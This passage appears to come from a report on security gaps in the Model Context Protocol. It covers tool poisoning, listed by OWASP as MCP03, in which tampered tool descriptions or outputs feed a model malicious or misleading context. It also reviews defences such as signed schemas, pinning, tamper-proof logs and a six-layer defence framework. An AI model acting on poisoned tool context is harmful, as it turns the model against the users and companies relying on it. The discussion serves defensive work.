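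SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The protocol already left the vetting of tool descriptions to others, so it had little responsibility to shift in that area.

OWASP's list, still in beta, includes tool poisoning as entry MCP03. The entry covers compromised tools, plugins and outputs that feed a model malicious, misleading or biased context. LatticeFlow, an AI company, links three controls to this entry in its risk framework. One is to sign all tool schemas and verify the signatures before use, which is close to what ETDI proposes and goes well beyond what MCP requires.

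Another OWASP entry recommends detailed, unalterable logs of tool calls and context changes. These logs can preserve the descriptions an investigator needs, but they do not stop an attack.

Pinning would also close the gap that the US National Security Agency warns about in its guidance. It would alert companies to changed descriptions, which they need to know about to follow Microsoft's advice on reviewing them.

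*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into six layers, from the model provider to the registry, and assigns each attack a primary defence at the earliest layer with enough information and authority to stop it. A second layer serves as a fallback. The paper compares this scheme with existing defences and finds that most protection is concentrated on the tools themselves, with persistent gaps in the application, the network connection and the supply chain.

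These assignments are based on reasoning about the architecture rather than measured results, so they do not show which defence would prevent the most harm. They do support giving the application a larger role, because it is the last place where a company's own software can stop a call before the tool runs, and it can do so without help from the supplier or the model provider.
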